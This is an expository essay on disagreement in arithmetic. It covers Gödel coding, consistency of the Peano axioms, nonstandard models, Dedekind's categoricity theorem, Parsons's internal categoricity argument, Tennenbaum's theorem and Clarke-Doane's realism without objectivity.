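Reasoners who accept all the usual assumptions about numbers, some of which ultrafinitists reject, can still disagree about arithmetic. Two reasoners can share the Peano axioms, including induction, and get the same value for every closed computation, yet give opposite answers about whether a general claim is true.

### The optimist and the pessimist

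Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the Peano axioms, but the optimist believes the axioms are consistent and the pessimist believes they are inconsistent. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to express these beliefs as claims about numbers, so the two disagree about arithmetic.

Give each symbol a number, say 1 for "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "S". A formula then becomes a product of primes, with the symbols' numbers as the exponents:

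```
0 = 0      2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1           =     90
0 = S0     2^1 × 3^2 × 5^3 × 7^1     = 15,750
```

A number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from its code. A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns the codes of its lines into a single number. For example, the list whose only line is 0 = S0 has the code 2^15,750. A clerk who decoded this number would see that the list isn't a proof, because 0 = S0 is not an axiom. Checking whether a particular number codes a proof of 0 = S0 is therefore always a closed computation.

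The Peano axioms are inconsistent exactly when they prove 0 = S0. So the optimist believes that no number codes such a proof, and the pessimist believes that some number does.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the pessimist doesn't contradict herself if the Peano axioms are consistent. Gödel constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when the axioms don't prove it. His first theorem shows that consistent axioms can't prove G. The Peano axioms are strong enough to reproduce this argument, so they prove "if the Peano axioms are consistent, then G". If they also proved their own consistency, they would prove G, which consistent axioms can't do. Robinson arithmetic is too weak to reproduce the argument, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes.

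If the pessimist's beliefs led to a contradiction, the Peano axioms would refute her extra belief and so prove their own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so her beliefs are consistent if the axioms are. The optimist's beliefs are consistent too, as long as the axioms are true of the natural numbers.

### A proof with a nonstandard code

The pessimist believes that some number codes a proof of 0 = S0, but she agrees with the optimist about every particular number. For each number that someone could reach by counting, including 0, 1 and 2, both can prove from the shared axioms that it doesn't code such a proof. She therefore differs from Nelson, who thought he could write out a contradiction.

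Gödel had shown earlier that every consistent set of first-order axioms is true of some collection of objects. (First-order statements can generalise about all numbers, but not about all properties of numbers.) So some collection fits the pessimist's beliefs, and it contains an object *c* that plays the role of the code. Since *c* isn't any ordinary number, it must be a nonstandard number, which obeys the Peano axioms but lies beyond everything reachable from 0:

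```
0, 1, 2, 3, ...     ..., c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, ...     ..., 2c − 1, 2c, 2c + 1, ...
```

There are infinitely many other chains, some between the ones shown. Like any other number, *c* is either even or odd and has a successor. But repeatedly subtracting 1 from *c* would never lead to 0. The supposed proof has a nonstandard number of lines, so nobody could write it out, even with unlimited time and paper. It isn't a proof in the ordinary sense, and it gives the optimist no reason to worry about the axioms.

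### Where consistent reasoners can differ

The shared axioms rule out many disagreements between reasoners whose beliefs are consistent:

| Question | Could they give opposite answers? |
|---|---|
| Is 7^13 equal to 96,889,010,407? | No, this is a closed computation |
| Does any number below 10^10^10 code a proof of 0 = S0? | No, a finite search settles it, even though nobody could finish the search |
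| Is *a* + 3 equal to 3 + *a* for every number *a*? | No, the axioms prove it by induction |
| Are the Peano axioms consistent? | Yes |
| Are there infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2? | Only if the Peano axioms leave the question open, and nobody knows whether they do |

In the dispute about consistency, the optimist is right about the ordinary numbers if his beliefs are consistent. He claims that every number passes a test that can be carried out by calculation. If an ordinary number failed, the shared axioms would prove that it failed, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. So if his beliefs are consistent, the pessimist's exception can only be a nonstandard number. The same reasoning applies to any claim of this type, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

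No single calculation could refute the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. However far someone searches without finding another pair, the next one could be further on. Picollo and Waxman (2023) use this example to explain why people expect arithmetical questions to have definite answers. They also distinguish two easily confused ideas, that our words pick out a unique structure and that every claim about that structure is definitely true or definitely false.

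### Yudkowsky's extra chains

The pessimist's beliefs fit a collection with more than one chain, so a natural response is to tell her that the numbers form only one. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Logical Pinpointing* (2012) shows why this is hard to state. In it, a speaker tries to explain numbers to a logician who came into existence five minutes ago and has never heard of them.

The speaker begins with 0 and says that every number has a successor. The logician pictures numbers that loop back to 0 or to 1, so the speaker rules them out with the weak theory's two statements about successors. The logician accepts that the "first chain" now goes on forever, but the speaker is alarmed to hear that there might be others. Even if 0 is the only number that isn't a successor, there could be separate chains that loop or run endlessly in both directions.

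Logicians rule out separate chains by stating induction for all properties. One such property is being on the chain that starts at 0. Zero has this property, and if a number has it, so does the next number. By induction, every number has it, so no number is on a separate chain.

Logicians call this second-order induction, because it generalises about properties as well as numbers. The first-order Peano axioms instead contain a separate induction axiom for each property expressible in the language of arithmetic. These axioms exclude the loops. For example, 0 isn't its own second successor, and if *x* isn't its own second successor, neither is S(*x*), so by induction no number is. But they can't exclude the endless chains, because no formula in that language is true of exactly the numbers reachable from 0.

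Adding more first-order axioms wouldn't rule out nonstandard numbers. Suppose we take every true first-order statement of arithmetic, add a new name *c*, and say that *c* is greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these additions, and a large enough ordinary number would satisfy them all. So there is no contradiction, and some collection of numbers that includes a nonstandard *c* satisfies every true statement. An alien whose numbers included nonstandard ones could therefore agree with us about every sentence in the language of arithmetic, including the general claims, and we couldn't detect the difference by asking it questions in that language.

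### Dedekind's uniqueness theorem

The German mathematician Richard Dedekind met the problem in the nineteenth century. Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, quote a letter in which he asked how to rid a number system of "alien intruders", extra elements that can't be reached by counting up from 0. He rejected defining the numbers as those we reach from 0 in a finite number of steps, because "finite number" is part of what he wanted to explain and the definition would be circular.

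In his solution, published in 1888, he considered every set that contains the starting element and the successor of each of its members. He defined the numbers as the elements that belong to all such sets. The set of ordinary numbers is one such set, and it contains no intruders, so the definition excludes them. This definition leads to the same induction principle that the logician gives in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

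Dedekind then proved that any two systems of this kind have the same structure. Suppose that an alien's system starts with 0′ and has the successor operation S′. We can match its numbers with ours as follows:

```
f(0)    = 0′
f(S(x)) = S′(f(x))
```

Induction on our numbers shows that each has a partner. Induction on the alien's numbers shows that each is a partner of one of ours, because 0′ is the partner of 0, and if *y* is the partner of *x*, then S′(*y*) is the partner of S(*x*).

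We must also show that no two of our numbers share a partner. Only 0 can be matched with 0′, since every other number's partner is a successor and 0′ is not. If S(*x*) and S(*z*) shared a partner, then *x* and *z* would also share one, because different numbers in the alien's system have different successors. By induction, the result holds for every number.

The matching also preserves sums, products and powers, since the recursion equations define all three in terms of the successor. A statement of arithmetic, such as the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, is therefore true of the alien's numbers exactly when it is true of ours.

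Yudkowsky's logician concludes that the second-order axioms already make every meaningful statement about numbers true or false. This concerns what follows from the axioms, and doesn't mean that anyone can prove each statement or its denial. The usual rules for reasoning about properties prove that the first-order Peano axioms are consistent, so the original pessimist would have to give up her extra belief. But Gödel's theorem also applies to the second-order axioms, so a new pessimist could accept them, add the belief that they are inconsistent, and never derive a contradiction.

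### What "all properties" covers

The uniqueness theorem depends on both systems using "all properties" in the same sense. Suppose the pessimist's "all" leaves out the property of being reachable from 0. Her system can then satisfy second-order induction as she understands it and still contain *c*. Adding "without exception" won't rule this out, because she can reinterpret that too, as Kripke's sceptic did.

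Button and Walsh (2015) explain in *Structure and Categoricity* why philosophers consider the appeal to second-order logic circular. To use Dedekind's theorem against the pessimist, we must already have ruled out the interpretations on which "all properties" covers only some of them. But the difference between "all" and "only some" is itself a mathematical idea, and it is as hard to specify as the numbers it was supposed to help us specify.

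Weaker additions to first-order logic have the same problem. If we add the phrase "there are finitely many", the pessimist might count *c* as finite. If we instead allow an infinitely long sentence saying that every number is 0, or the successor of 0, or the successor of that, and so on, she would need to understand "and so on", which is what we were trying to explain.

Wright (1994) describes a related problem that Dummett found in Gödel's results. If we have a definite conception of number, any systematic description of it will leave open some statements that the conception settles. We would then mean more than we could show by our use of words.

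Button and Walsh also report a good reply to the sceptic. The sceptic's argument relies on first-order logic, whose formulas can have any finite length. Someone who uses this logic to question whether we understand "finite" therefore "saws off the branch on which she sits". The reply shows that the sceptic needs the idea of finiteness as much as we do, but it doesn't explain how any of us came to have it.

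### Kurt and Michael compare numbers

The philosopher Charles Parsons tried to avoid claims about all properties. He imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael, who each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor" and wonder whether their numbers have the same structure. Each treats induction as an open-ended rule that applies to any well-defined predicate he comes to understand.

When Kurt learns Michael's words, he can therefore use them in his own inductions. He matches his zero with Michael's, then matches the successors of each pair he has already matched, as in Dedekind's proof. Michael can do the same, and neither has to specify every property that induction applies to.

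The argument applies to the optimist and the pessimist. She might explain their disagreement by saying that his numbers are only the beginning of hers. Her 0 would then be one of his numbers, and whenever one of her numbers was among his, the next would be too. If she let induction apply to his word "number", she would have to conclude that all her numbers, including *c*, were among his. Their extra beliefs would then contradict each other, so either one of them would have to give up an extra belief, or she would have to admit that her induction doesn't cover his vocabulary.

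One objection to Parsons's argument comes from Maddy and Väänänen, who prove that extending first-order induction to the other speaker's words isn't enough by itself to match the two speakers' numbers. If nothing connects the two sets of numbers, we can replace Michael's ordinary numbers with a suitable nonstandard system, and every first-order statement that Kurt and Michael accept stays true. Defining the matching takes something more, such as a rule that lets Kurt define a function step by step from his numbers to Michael's. Maddy and Väänänen find versions of the theorem that work, but these require Kurt to start with either a wider number system that contains both sets or the assumption that he and Michael are talking about the same objects. It is hard to see how he could know either in advance.

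A sceptic can object that the argument is circular because "any well-defined predicate" is no clearer than "all properties". Parsons can answer that people can follow a rule without a list of the cases it will cover, and that Kurt needs only to accept each new predicate as he learns it. This seems to describe correctly how people use induction, but the sceptic can still ask why Kurt is entitled to assume that Michael would accept the same new predicates.

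Button and Walsh think that Parsons's argument can show at most that Kurt and Michael share a practice, and that it can't refute a sceptic about what their words refer to. *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity* argues that later results of this type, which use second-order logic, also fail to show that every arithmetical claim has a definite truth value. Parsons's argument also requires the two reasoners to converse. An alien that received a broadcast like Lincos could learn our words, but we wouldn't know whether it used them in its own inductions.

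Some humans may not treat induction as Parsons supposes. Maddy and Väänänen describe experiments in which Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez showed college students a picture proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Adding three dots to a single dot makes a square of four, adding five more makes a square of nine, and so on. The researchers asked students who understood the claim, and expected it to hold for the first seven or eight odd numbers, whether it might fail for some large number. Only a third of those with training in proofs, and fewer than a tenth of the others, ruled this out. Nearly 40% of the untrained students found an exception plausible, and one said that with really high numbers "maybe it gets kind of fuzzy".

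Unlike the pessimist, these students doubted a claim that the Peano axioms prove. If the claim holds for *n*, adding the next odd number gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². The students seem not to have applied induction to every number. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that two people can agree about every sum they check without sharing the general idea of number that Parsons had in mind.

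### Tennenbaum's theorem and computable addition

Another way to exclude nonstandard numbers is to point out that we can add. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable nonstandard system that obeys the Peano axioms has computable addition. A system is countable if we can label its elements with ordinary numerals. Its addition is computable if a program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum. The theorem is usually shortened, as in Kaye's *Tennenbaum's Theorem for Models of Arithmetic*, to the statement that Peano arithmetic has no recursive nonstandard models.

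The proof uses a task that no program can do. All programs can be listed in order. Some print 0 and stop, some print 1 and stop, and the rest do something else or run forever. The task is to answer "yes" or "no" for every program on the list, with "yes" for those that print 0 and stop and "no" for those that print 1 and stop. If a program could do this, someone could use it to write another that gets the answer about itself, then prints 1 and stops if the answer is "yes" or prints 0 and stops if it is "no", so either answer would be wrong.

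But every nonstandard system contains an element *d* that encodes such a set of answers. The *n*th prime divides *d* if program *n* prints 0, and doesn't divide it if program *n* prints 1. To get *d*, we choose a nonstandard number *k*, find which of the first *k* programs print 0 within *k* steps, and multiply the corresponding primes.

If a program could add the system's elements, it could read these answers. To test whether 5 divides *d*, for example, it would search for an element *e* such that *e* + *e* + *e* + *e* + *e* equals *d* or falls short of it by 1, 2, 3 or 4. Such an element always exists, so the search would end. The program could do this for every prime and so complete the impossible task. The system's addition therefore can't be computable.

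Humans can program a computer to add any two numbers. If aliens can do the same for all of their numbers, it seems that neither species has nonstandard numbers. If the pessimist had a program that could add all her numbers, *c* couldn't be one of them.

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, argue that the theorem doesn't help anyone really worried about which numbers we mean. The Big Questions' *That Does Not Compute* (2012) retells their dialogue with a worried speaker called Thoralf. He asks what a computation is, and we say that it has a finite number of steps. He asks what "finite" means, and we say that a standard natural number can count the steps. He then asks what a standard natural number is, which returns us to his original worry. The pessimist can use the same reply. Her axioms prove that the school method of addition always finishes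 after some number of steps, but for her that number may be nonstandard.

A defender could say that computing is something we do, so we don't need to define it first. We can see that a machine has printed an answer and stopped without consulting a theory of finite numbers. This is a reasonable answer for calculations that somebody completes, but the optimist and the pessimist already agreed about those closed computations. For numbers too large for any machine, we still have to say what the machine would do if it ran long enough, and Thoralf can ask how long that is.

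### Realism without objectivity

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that even if the optimist and the pessimist are talking about numbers that exist independently of them, it doesn't follow that only one can be right. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane define realism as the view that there is an independent reality, and objectivity as the view that only one side in a disagreement can be right. They accept realism about mathematics but deny that mathematics is fully objective.

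Their model is Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that if a straight line crosses two others and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. This is true of Euclidean lines but not always of hyperbolic ones. If both kinds of line exist, two people who seem to disagree about the postulate can both be right, because they mean different things by "line" and are describing independent facts.

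Ash and Clarke-Doane suggest that disputes about axioms are often like this. They argue that mathematicians lack shared evidence to settle such disputes, whereas scientists with rival theories mostly share their observations. Mathematicians' intuitions conflict even about basic claims. For example, Doron Zeilberger calls himself a Platonist but denies that every integer has a successor. Ash and Clarke-Doane would therefore ask whether a concept of set that satisfies a disputed axiom is useful for some purpose, rather than whether the axiom is really true. On this view, an alien with other axioms might have made no mistake, even if its mathematics describes a reality independent of the alien.

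The parallel postulate is a poor model for the dispute about consistency. Ash and Clarke-Doane acknowledge this, noting that Gödel's second theorem makes it consistent "to say false things about consistency". If every consistent theory is true of its own subject, the pessimist's theory is true of something. But they point out that her claim that the Peano axioms are inconsistent holds only in nonstandard systems, where "proof" may not mean what we mean by it. She would then be right about her own system without having shown that the axioms are inconsistent. They leave open whether a theory needs more than consistency to describe part of mathematical reality.

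The optimist could ask the pessimist about a machine that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops if it finds the code of a proof of 0 = S0. If the pessimist expects it to stop after an ordinary number of steps, they really disagree, and she is wrong if the axioms are consistent. If she means only that it stops at step *c*, both could be right about their own numbers, and neither would ever see it stop.
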